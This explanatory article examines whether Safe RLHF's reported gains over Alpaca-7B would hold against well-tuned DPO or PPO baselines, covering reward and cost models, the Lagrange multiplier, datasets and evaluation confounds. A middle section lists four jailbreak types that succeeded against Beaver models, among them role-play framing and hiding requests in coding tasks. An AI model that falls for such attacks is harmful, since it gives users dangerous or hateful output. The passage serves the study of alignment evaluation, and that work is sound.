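# Do the gains of Safe RLHF and constrained alignment methods hold against stronger baselines than Alpaca?

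## What is an Alpaca-style baseline, and what can a comparison with it show?

Safe RLHF trains a language model to be helpful while keeping a learned measure of harm below a limit. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, turns people's judgments of a model's answers into a training signal. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University introduced the method in *Safe RLHF* (2023), and related constrained methods followed. Papers on these methods usually start from Alpaca-7B, a small 2023 model that learned to follow instructions by imitation and had no safety training. Many also measure their gains against it. An Alpaca-style baseline, the model a new method is compared with, is therefore the starting model before the method is applied.

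### The training methods

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect instructions with good answers and train the model to give those answers higher probability. For an instruction $x$ and an answer $y$, the loss is $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The model learns only by imitating good answers, so it gets no direct signal about which answers to avoid.

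Preference pairs supply that signal. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these judgments are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

A reward model is a network trained on preference pairs to score answers. Most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores. For a prompt $x$ and reward model $r$, this probability is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a gap of 0, people are equally likely to prefer either answer, and with a gap of 1, they prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices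 as probable as possible. Safe RLHF adds a second network of this kind, the cost model, which scores harm.

In ordinary RLHF the model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model toward answers with higher scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The KL term measures how far the model has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model that training started from, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the model can drift toward odd answers on which the reward model is no longer accurate. The standard algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which clips its updates to keep training stable. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists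 Safe RLHF among the extensions of PPO.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result: the model that maximizes the objective above is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then normalized. Solving that equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

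$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Minimizing the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Two DPO runs on identical data can yield very different models if they use different values of $\beta$. For two answers with a true reward gap of 1, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds of the better answer over the worse one by about 7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

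### Alpaca

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford built Alpaca to give academics an instruction-following model they could afford to study. They started with LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. To get example answers for training, they gave 175 human-written examples to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and had it generate 52,000 more, for less than $500. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight GPUs and cost under $100.

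Five authors compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 in a blind test. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89, which surprised them, though they acknowledged that the test was small. They also reported short answers, frequent hallucination and some toxic output, and wrote that "we have not designed adequate safety measures". The public demo had a content filter, but it was not part of the model.

A larger test by an overlapping group soon gave a lower estimate. In *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers compared models with text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions. Alpaca won 40.7% of the time. A version trained on only 10,000 of Alpaca's examples won 44.3%, so the extra data had helped little. Further training that version with ordinary PPO on human preference pairs, without a harm limit or cost model, raised its win rate to 55.1%. Part of the rise may reflect length, since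 the average answer more than doubled and the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer ones. Still, by mid-2023 it was clear that plain preference training could make a model like Alpaca considerably more helpful.

Safe RLHF starts from Alpaca-7B (reproduced), Peking University's reproduction of Stanford's Alpaca. It uses the same base model and the same 52,000 examples as the original. However, its model card, which PaddleNLP's *alpaca-7b-reproduced* page copies, lists a different training backend and conversation template, so Stanford's numbers are only a rough guide to the reproduction's quality. The reproduction explained how to launder money when asked.

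Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B because it had basic chat abilities at a size they could train repeatedly, and because it produced both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompts. They added that this starting point let them see improvements more clearly. That is a sensible way to pick a test bed, but it means they chose the model partly because it had room to improve, and a weak starting model can inflate a gain. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) still uses Alpaca-7B for its safety experiments.

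### BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

The training data comes from the same university. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took questions from existing red-teaming collections, which people had written to provoke harmful answers from chatbots. They used Alpaca-7B to generate several answers to each question, with a high sampling temperature for variety. More than 70 crowdworkers then annotated the results in two stages.

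In the first stage, an annotator checks a question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violation, self-harm, drugs and weapons, and financial crime. The annotator labels the answer "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. In the second stage, the annotator ranks the answers to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking ignores harm, so a thorough recipe for methamphetamine counts as helpful because it does what the user asked, though it also counts as extremely harmful. In the harmlessness ranking, safe answers always come above unsafe ones.

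The smaller release of BeaverTails holds 30,207 question–answer pairs, 57% of them unsafe, and 30,144 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. The larger one holds about 334,000 annotated pairs, and its judgments are noisy. Crowdworkers agreed on the safety label 82% of the time, but their preferences agreed only 62% of the time on helpfulness and 61% on harmlessness.

PKU-SafeRLHF is a sibling dataset with the same kinds of label. Its 30K version has about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. *Suan* (2026) describes each entry as a prompt, two answers and a yes-or-no safety label for each answer. Version 1.0, which the project's changelog on Ecosyste.ms dates to June 2024, is much larger. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe 265,000 question–answer pairs, 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. The answers came from Alpaca and two successors,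 which the group made by fine-tuning Llama 2 and Llama 3 on the same 52,000 Alpaca examples. Two papers that name PKU-SafeRLHF may therefore report models trained on different data.

Alpaca thus generated much of the data and also served as the starting point. This suits DPO, which works best when the reference model resembles the model that generated the answers. It also makes the whole test bed depend on one weak model, and Alpaca was weak on safety even for its time. On 140 red-team prompts in the BeaverTails study, it gave a noticeably smaller share of safe answers than Vicuna-7B, a chat model of the same size that roughly matched OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo.

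### Three comparisons

Suppose a paper reports that its new method improves helpfulness and harmlessness. The meaning depends on what the authors compared it with.

A comparison with the starting model shows whether training had any effect. A same-data baseline trains the same starting model on the same preference data with a simpler method, such as DPO, so comparing against it shows whether the new method did more than the simpler one. If the baseline is also well-tuned, meaning its settings were searched as thoroughly as the new method's, the comparison shows whether the new method's central idea explains the difference. The scores below are invented. The harmless ratio is the share of answers that a judge scores as safe.

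| Model (invented scores) | Helpfulness, 0–100 | Harmless ratio, % |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, SFT only | 40 | 50 |
| New constrained method | 60 | 90 |
| DPO, same data, first settings tried | 52 | 80 |
| DPO, same data, well tuned | 59 | 89 |
| DPO, helpfulness rankings only, well tuned | 66 | 35 |

The new method gains 20 points of helpfulness and 40 of harmlessness over the starting model, 8 and 10 over DPO at its first settings, and 1 and 1 over well-tuned DPO. With 500 test prompts, a harmless ratio near 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so that last gap could be due to chance. "Improves both" describes all three results. If tuned DPO had instead reached 89% harmless only by dropping to 48 on helpfulness, the constrained method would have shown a 12-point gain in helpfulness that ordinary training could not achieve.

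A baseline trained on the "same data" can still get less information. Constrained methods usually use the helpfulness ranking, the harmlessness ranking and the safety labels, while standard DPO uses a single ranking. A DPO baseline trained only on the helpfulness ranking has the same prompts and answers but no safety judgments. In this dataset, that ranking will sometimes favor a harmful answer because it is more helpful, such as a better recipe for methamphetamine, so beating this baseline on harmlessness proves very little. A fair baseline also needs the safety judgments, for instance through a combined ranking.

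Tuning has a large effect on the strength of a DPO baseline. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained DPO over a dense grid of learning rates and betas. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which gives the best an 84.5% chance of beating the worst head to head. DPO's improvement over the SFT starting point was 176 points, and the worst settings finished below that starting point. A new method could therefore beat a badly tuned DPO by more than DPO's entire improvement over SFT. Borrowing settings from an earlier paper is also risky, because good settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or datasets. Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss, a common shortcut, gave a result about halfway between the best and worst choices on average.

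Many reported advantages elsewhere in preference training have already shrunk when methods were compared on equal terms. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates for DPO and its rivals, and found that after tuning the rivals performed about as well as DPO or worse. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared plain DPO with 19 variants on grade-school mathematics, with five runs each in a shared codebase, and found none significantly better. The ranking also changed with model size. The SimPO variant was significantly worse than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but did better than DPO at 7 billion.

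Neither of those studies measured harm. Constrained methods also add safety labels and handle two goals at once, rather than only adjusting a loss function, so their gains may hold up better than those of the DPO variants did. The studies' results are a reason to ask for a comparison with a well-tuned baseline, but they don't predict its outcome.

### The claim at stake

Dai and colleagues report that, according to human evaluators, Safe RLHF significantly improved both helpfulness and safety over Alpaca. Developers generally expect safety training to make a model somewhat less helpful. A model that refuses every risky question is safe but of little use, and Dai and colleagues describe the two goals as often in conflict. If safety training can make a model more helpful, developers have much less reason to skimp on it.

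A gain over Alpaca cannot establish this alone, because it combines two effects. Preference training makes an SFT model more helpful with or without a safety component, as the AlpacaFarm result shows, and the safety component may then take away some of that gain. In the invented table, the constrained method scores 20 points above its starting model on helpfulness but 6 points below the DPO model trained for helpfulness alone. A comparison with only the starting model would miss that 6-point loss. Comparing the constrained method with the helpfulness-only run measures how much helpfulness is lost to safety on this data. Comparing it with the well-tuned run that includes the safety judgments shows whether it loses less helpfulness than ordinary training would.

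BeaverTails trained Alpaca with ordinary PPO on a single ranking that blended helpfulness and harmlessness, then used GPT-4 to compare the result with the original Alpaca. The PPO model won 65% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 69% on harmlessness, so ordinary RLHF improved both. Safe RLHF won by more, at 86% and 83%. Its margin over PPO is the evidence for the constrained method, provided that a better-tuned PPO would not have closed it.

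## How does Safe RLHF work, and what did it gain over Alpaca?

In Safe RLHF, annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately, and a separate network learns to score each. Only the reinforcement learning step combines the two scores, using a weight that changes during training. Dai and colleagues ran the whole process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, and named the resulting models Beaver v1, v2 and v3.

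### Separate labels

The labels follow the BeaverTails scheme, which gives each answer a safety label and ranks answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. With a single overall ranking, each annotator would have to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for help. Dai and colleagues checked whether this makes labels noisier. On answers from the first round, crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on overall preference. When the researchers spot-checked a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate judgments and fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

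The gain in agreement is modest and may not hold in other datasets. Ji and colleagues reported that in the larger BeaverTails release, crowdworkers agreed on the separate rankings only about as often as they did on the single ranking in the Safe RLHF study. Crowdworkers also need training to separate helpfulness from harmlessness. Dai and colleagues found early on that they could struggle with the distinction, so the team wrote two annotation guides and kept only the 70 of about 200 candidates who matched at least 90% of an answer key.

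### The reward model and the cost model

Both scoring networks start from LLaMA-7B, with the final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The reward model $r$ learns from the helpfulness ranking alone, with the standard Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $y_w$ is the more helpful answer and $y_l$ the less helpful one.

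The cost model $c$ is used to limit harm, so it also needs a threshold at which an answer stops being acceptable. Comparisons alone do not supply one, because a loss of this form depends only on differences between scores, and adding 100 to every answer's score would leave it unchanged. This does not matter when the aim is to make a score as high as possible. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues give the need for a threshold as the reason the standard preference model does not suit harmlessness.

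They fix the threshold with the safety labels. Let $y_+$ be the more harmful answer of a pair and $y_-$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for an answer labeled harmful and $-1$ for an answer labeled safe. The cost loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(c(x,y_+) - c(x,y_-)\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_+\, c(x,y_+)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_-\, c(x,y_-)\big)\right].$$

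The ranking term on the left orders the two answers. The two classification terms on the right are small only when harmful answers have positive costs and safe answers have negative ones.

If the cost model gives a harmful answer a cost of 5 and a safe answer a cost of 3, the order is right and the gap is 2, so the ranking term is 0.13. Costs of 1 and −1 have the same gap and therefore the same ranking term. The classification terms add up to 3.06 for costs of 5 and 3, because the safe answer's cost should be negative, but to only 0.63 for costs of 1 and −1. Training therefore moves the scores until zero divides safe answers from harmful ones.

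The classification terms also fit the Bradley–Terry model. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer exactly on the border of acceptability and set its cost to zero. Labeling an answer harmful then amounts to ranking it as more harmful than this borderline answer. An answer with a cost of 2 has a probability of $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, of counting as worse than the borderline answer. Nobody has to write the borderline answer, because the safety label already shows which side of it a real answer falls on.

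An ablation supports training the cost model on safety labels as well as harmlessness rankings. When Dai and colleagues trained it on the first round's rankings alone, it ordered 69.5% of test pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels. With both, those figures rose to 74.5% and 95.6%. The safety labels improved the ranking as well as setting the threshold between safe and unsafe responses.

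The cost model's classification accuracy fell from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third, perhaps because the remaining harmful answers were less blatant. Safe RLHF limits the cost model's estimate of harm, and in the later rounds that estimate had the wrong sign for about one answer in seven.

### From every answer to the average answer

Ideally, the trained model would earn the highest possible reward while every answer to every prompt had a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues start with this goal but replace it, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee it. Training samples only a few of the enormous number of answers a language model could give.

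Their substitute limits the average. Write $J_R$ for the average reward of the model's answers, and define

$$J_C = \mathbb{E}\,[\,c(x,y)\,] + d.$$

The task is now to maximize $J_R$ subject to $J_C \le 0$, so the average cost may not exceed $-d$, where $d$ is a safety margin. Dai and colleagues set $d$ to 0 in the first round and to 3 in the later rounds, which therefore require an average cost of $-3$ or lower.

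The average cost can meet the limit while some answers remain harmful. If nine answers have a cost of −6 and the tenth has a cost of +20, the average is −3.4, which satisfies even the stricter limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* calls this problem "safety compensation", where some answers stay unsafe while others become more restrictive than they need to be. More than a quarter of the first round's prompts were unrelated to safety, and innocuous answers to them lower the average without making any dangerous answer safer. The margin $d$ makes harmful answers rarer but does not limit how harmful any single answer can be.

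### The Lagrange multiplier

Safe RLHF turns the limit into a price on harm. The price is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and the problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the language model. If a model breaks the limit, $J_C$ is positive, and raising $\lambda$ makes the bracket grow without bound, so such a model cannot be the minimum. If a model stays strictly within the limit, $J_C$ is negative, the maximizing $\lambda$ is 0, and only the reward remains. The solution is therefore the model with the highest reward among those that respect the limit.

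Training cannot solve this in one step, so it alternates between updating the language model and updating $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ fixed, PPO shifts the model toward answers with a higher $r - \lambda c$. Training then raises or lowers $\lambda$ depending on whether the average cost is above or below the limit.

Suppose the model can answer a prompt with a detailed but harmful response, with reward 4 and cost 3, or a cautious one, with reward 1 and cost −2. At $\lambda = 0$, the harmful answer scores 4 and the cautious one 1, so training favors the harmful answer. At $\lambda = 1$, they score 1 and 3, so training favors the cautious answer, as it does for any $\lambda$ above 0.6.

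The update rule for the multiplier is

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C,$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ above zero. Dai and colleagues estimate $J_C$ from a moving average of recent costs, which smooths out the noise of individual batches.

The following run uses invented costs, a margin of zero, a starting $\lambda$ of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The last column gives the share of the combined training signal that comes from cost, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which starts at 50%.

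| Update | Average cost | λ before | λ after | Cost's share after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 2 | +1 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 58% |
| 3 | −3 | 1.38 | 0.91 | 48% |

At the first update, the model's average cost is 2 above the limit, so the logarithm of $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.2 and $\lambda$ itself to about 1.22. Harmful answers are now penalized more, and after some PPO training the average cost has dropped to +1. This is still too high, so $\lambda$ rises again, to 1.38. By the third update the model is well within the limit, so $\lambda$ drops to 0.91 and the reward has more influence again. The actual first round used a learning rate of 0.01, which would have raised $\lambda$ only to 1.02 at the first update.

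Because the current $\lambda$ appears in the update, a small $\lambda$ changes slowly. In this example, an average cost of +2 would raise $\lambda$ by 22% at $\lambda = 1$ but by only 2% at $\lambda = 0.1$. If a long run of safe answers has brought $\lambda$ close to zero, it can take many updates to rise again when harmful answers return.

Two further details of the training loss matter to anyone who wants to build a fair baseline. The first is the KL penalty, which holds the model near its reference model. Dai and colleagues divide the combined loss by $1+\lambda$ to keep the size of the updates steady. In the ICLR 2024 version of the paper, the model in effect trains on

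$$\frac{r - \lambda c}{1+\lambda}$$

with a KL penalty of full strength $\beta$. At $\lambda = 1$, the reward therefore counts half as much against the penalty as it would in ordinary PPO with the same $\beta$. In the October 2023 preprint, Dai and colleagues give formulas that apply only half of $\beta$, although both versions list the coefficient as 0.1. A PPO baseline with "the same beta" could thus be held to its starting point more loosely than Safe RLHF or about equally, depending on which formulas the code follows.

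Each reinforcement learning update also includes the ordinary SFT loss on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, which Dai and colleagues used because they had no access to LLaMA's pretraining data. They gave this loss a weight of 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third, so it pulled the model less strongly toward Alpaca's training examples each round.

### Three rounds

Each round begins with a new mix of prompts. The current model generates three to six different answers to each prompt, and crowdworkers label the answers and compare them in pairs. Dai and colleagues then train a new reward model and a new cost model on these labels and run the constrained reinforcement learning. Alpaca generated the answers for the first round, Beaver v1 for the second and Beaver v2 for the third.

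| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts unrelated to safety | 1,448 | 1,480 | 1,501 |
| Safety prompts the model already handled | 379 | 1,449 | 2,471 |
| Safety prompts it did not yet handle | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| Red-team prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Pairs with two safe answers | 12,811 | 18,786 | 27,639 |
| Pairs with one safe answer | 4,837 | 5,398 | 3,688 |
| Pairs with two harmful answers | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |
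| Highest average cost allowed | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Alpaca-7B had basic chat abilities at a manageable size, but it also mattered to Dai and colleagues that it gave both harmless and harmful answers. The cost model needs examples on both sides of its zero line, and the table shows that Alpaca supplied many of each. In the first round, 44% of the pairs held two harmful answers, 41% held two safe ones, and 15% held one of each. By the third round, only 6% held two harmful answers, partly because many more of the prompts were ones the model already handled. Even so, the method has fewer harmful answers to learn from as its starting model gets safer.

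Red-teaming was meant to make up for this. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model by hand, studied which attacks worked and added prompts that exposed the same weaknesses. They sorted the successful attacks into four types:

- The model refuses but gives harmful information anyway. Asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver v1 declined and then discussed knives and guns.
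- The user sets up a role or a scenario. Beaver v1 argued that all Muslims are dangerous when the prompt asked it to speak as someone who believed this.
- The user asks for the good side of something harmful. Beaver v2 listed advantages of restricting access to education.
- The user hides the request inside a formatting or programming task. Beaver v1 wrote a Python program that judged government officials by race.

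Dai and colleagues show Beaver v3 refusing in each of these cases. Three of the refusals are clear improvements. The one about education is open to argument, because a student preparing for a debate might reasonably ask for arguments for a policy that most people reject.

The reference model also changes between rounds. The KL penalty measures distance from Alpaca in the first round and from Beaver v1 in the second, so the model can move further from Alpaca without a larger penalty. Beaver v3 is the product of three rounds of training and about 95,000 response pairs, each ranked for both helpfulness and harmlessness. A baseline trained once on the first round's data would have had one round of training and about a third of the labels.

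Each round took about two weeks of annotation, a week of quality control and 10 to 20 hours of training. Dai and colleagues estimate total costs of about $70,000 for annotation and $120,000 for training equipment.

### The gains over Alpaca

Dai and colleagues found no existing test set that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness, so they built their own. They wrote prompts for each of the 14 harm categories, took others from public datasets that they had kept out of training, and added 10% of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. The helpfulness scores therefore largely measure helpfulness on sensitive questions and may not fully reflect everyday use.

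GPT-4 and human evaluators each compared the models in pairs, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. GPT-4 was instructed to score each answer out of 10, using criteria such as accuracy, completeness and depth for helpfulness and the 14 categories for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues then converted the win rates into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, and set Alpaca's score to 1,000. The last column below converts each gain into the share of comparisons Beaver v3 would be expected to win against Alpaca on the usual Elo scale.

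| Quality | Judge | Gain of Beaver v3 over Alpaca | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | +244.91 | 80% |
| Helpfulness | Humans | +363.86 | 89% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | +268.31 | 82% |
| Harmlessness | Humans | +237.98 | 80% |

Crowdworkers also labeled the answers safe or harmful. They marked 53.08% of Alpaca's answers as harmful and 2.45% of Beaver v3's.

These gains are large, and human judges and GPT-4 agree on their direction. Dai and colleagues describe the two sets of ratings as almost consistent, which is more accurate for harmlessness than for helpfulness. The ratings differ by 30 points on harmlessness, but humans put the helpfulness gain 119 points higher than GPT-4 did.

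Dai and colleagues also trained another reward model and cost model on data from all three rounds, which let them score every Beaver on the same scale. Alpaca's answers fell almost evenly on both sides of the zero-cost line. The first two rounds mainly lowered cost, and the third mainly raised reward while most answers stayed safe. Dai and colleagues interpret this as the pattern one would expect from a method that stops pushing on harm once the limit is met. However, the third round also introduced new labels, new prompts and a weaker SFT loss, so the multiplier may not be the whole explanation.

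Some features of the test favor Beaver v3, though none comes close to explaining a drop of 50 points in harmful answers. The crowdworkers who judged the answers came from the workforce that labeled the training data, so they applied the definition of harm that the model had trained on. The red-team prompts came from attacks that had succeeded against Beaver v1 or v2, which puts those two at a disadvantage. Dai and colleagues also chose among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, to avoid ones that had learned to exploit errors in the reward and cost models. They screened checkpoints using human ratings on a small test set and the additional scoring models, then ran only the promising ones on the full test set. If the small set was part of the full one, the final scores are slightly too high. In the ICLR version, they say they selected checkpoints the same way for every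 reinforcement learning method they compared.

The gains cannot all be attributed to the constraint and the moving multiplier, because Beaver v3's training also included three rounds of human preference labels, hundreds of red-team prompts and reinforcement learning. To separate these effects, Dai and colleagues trained baselines with ordinary PPO and with fixed weights on the cost.

### The limits that Dai and colleagues name

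Most of the limitations Dai and colleagues report concern resources. They lacked a large set of high-quality SFT data, which they think could have improved both helpfulness and harmlessness. They used the first LLaMA as their base model and suggest that switching to the newer Llama 2 could raise performance. They also mention the high cost of the work and their lack of pretraining data.

The Beaver models also handle only single questions, so the results do not cover a user who works toward a harmful request over several turns. Training covers two qualities, and Dai and colleagues hope to add more. They changed only the model itself, so they also recommend checking prompts before the model runs and answers afterward.

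In their remarks about SFT data and the base model, Dai and colleagues in effect acknowledge that Alpaca was a weak starting point, but they treat this only as a reason to expect better models from the same method.

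## How can a weak starting model make a safety method look better than it is?

A weak starting model can inflate a safety method's gain in four ways. It leaves a lot of harm to remove, and it may lack skills that better supervised training would have taught. The finished model may also have learned from prompts and labels that the starting model never saw, or it may descend from a different pretrained model. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others, and only some clearly apply to Safe RLHF.

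### Headroom

In the test by Dai and colleagues, about 53% of Alpaca's answers were harmful, and the rate was about 95% lower for Beaver v3. The same proportional cut would lower the rate by less than 5 percentage points for a model that started at 5%. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on the starting model, and the final rate of harmful answers is a better basis for comparing methods.

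Much of Alpaca's room for safety improvement seems to come from its training examples. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* tests RePO, a method that penalizes each harmful answer instead of the average, on Alpaca-7B and on Llama 3.2 3B, a newer and smaller Meta model first fine-tuned on Alpaca's examples. Before RePO training, Peking University's cost model rated 43.99% of Alpaca-7B's answers safe and 41.59% of the newer model's. GPT-4, which judged a partly different set of prompts, rated 23.74% and 21.98% safe. A newer pretrained model therefore has about as much room to improve as the old one if it learns from the same examples.

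Several quite different safety methods can make a weak starting model much safer. The RePO paper started from Alpaca-7B and compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which applies DPO to safety and helpfulness one after the other. The three models' responses were 81% to 96% safe according to the cost model and 51% to 72% safe according to GPT-4, which was still at least double Alpaca's share. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that even plain DPO on harmlessness rankings raised the share of safe responses from 45% to 76%.

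Room to improve does not guarantee a large gain, though. Starting from Llama 3.2 3B, SACPO reached only 53.73% on the cost model, although it had just as much room to improve. A 40-point jump from Alpaca therefore shows that a method works, but it is little evidence that the method is better than its rivals.

### Missing skills

Alpaca tended to give short answers. Preference training can make such a model more helpful by favoring fuller answers, but the model might have learned to give those more directly from better examples.

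Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested this idea for AI feedback, where a strong model instead of a person picks the better answer in each preference pair. They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. With these they trained pretrained models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families in three ways:

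- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90%, with GPT-4 picking the better answer in each pair.
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

SFT used only 10% of the prompts, but Llama 7B did almost as well with 10% of the examples as with all of them. Each preference pair contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the model in training, which worked better than using two answers from the model itself. For evaluation, AlpacaEval had GPT-4 compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003. GPT-4 had also provided the training feedback, using the same judging instructions, which should have favored the models trained on its preferences.

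Adding DPO on GPT-4's feedback after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers could raise the win rate by more than 10 points, though Llama 7B gained much less. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers matched or beat this two-stage method on every pretrained model. When Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4's answers for SFT in the two-stage method too, DPO added little or nothing. They found the same pattern with Claude as both teacher and judge, and concluded that the gains from AI feedback were almost entirely due to pairing a weak teacher for SFT with a stronger judge for feedback.

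A small simulation by Sharma and colleagues suggests one explanation. It used 100 possible answers of known quality, with the teacher's answers clustered around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher gave a higher average reward than preference training on the student's own answers, even though the preference labels were accurate. The student produced too few good answers for the training to reinforce.

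They also found that the pretrained model mattered more than the source of the preference pairs. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates after DPO.

| Pretrained model | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the source of the answers moved the result by 2.6 points, while changing the pretrained model moved it by 23.5.

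Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT but used the same learning rate and beta for DPO on every model. DPO depends strongly on its settings, so they may have underestimated DPO. However, this doesn't readily explain why the same DPO settings helped so much after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers and so little after SFT on GPT-4's.

Sharma and colleagues' experiment with PPO shows how weak a baseline can be when resources are short. On Mistral 7B, the best of five PPO settings raised the SFT model's win rate by only 3.4 points, while DPO raised it by 14.4 with the same preference pairs. The researchers suspect that their limited computing budget held PPO back.

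Safe RLHF meets some of the same conditions. Sharma and colleagues name Alpaca's dataset among those with a relatively weak teacher, and GPT-4 was one of the judges that preferred Beaver v3. Part of Beaver v3's gain in helpfulness probably comes from skills that better SFT would have taught, but we can't tell from the study how large that part is.

Sharma and colleagues' result may not apply to Safe RLHF, which used human preferences. They warn against extending it to human feedback, where other researchers have documented clear gains over SFT. They suggest that people writing example answers at scale may write worse answers than they would choose when comparing two. This explanation only partly fits Alpaca, because people provided the preference labels but a language model wrote the example answers.

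The study also did not measure harm. A model trained on a stronker model's answers could learn to refuse as well as to answer more fully, but only if the prompts included harmful requests. A direct test would be to fine-tune LLaMA-7B on a strong, safe model's answers to the Safe RLHF prompts and compare the resulting model with Beaver.

### Which answers the model imitates

More SFT does not by itself make a model safe. Before comparing preference methods, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a reproduced Alpaca for three more passes through PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They did this to create a common reference model for the later training, not as a safety method. Peking University's unified cost model classified 45.49% of the resulting model's answers to the test prompts as safe. GPT-4 rated 53.01% safe, and human raters rated 43% safe in a smaller test of 100 questions.

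The extra training seems to have changed very little. Using the cost model from the first round of Safe RLHF, the RePO team measured 43.99% for Alpaca-7B, and Kim and colleagues measured 45.25% for their further-trained version. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different copies of Alpaca and different versions of the test set.

The likely reason is that many of the answers were harmful, and SFT raises the probability of whatever answers it trains on. Counted pair by pair, about 51% of the answers in the first round of Safe RLHF data were harmful, so a model that imitated them would still give harmful answers about half the time. Imitating only the more helpful answer in each pair would not solve the problem, because the helpfulness ranking ignores harm.

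Training only on answers labeled "safe" would make a stronger baseline, and the dataset already has those labels. Many of those answers came from Alpaca, though, so training on them could make the model more cautious but would add few new skills.

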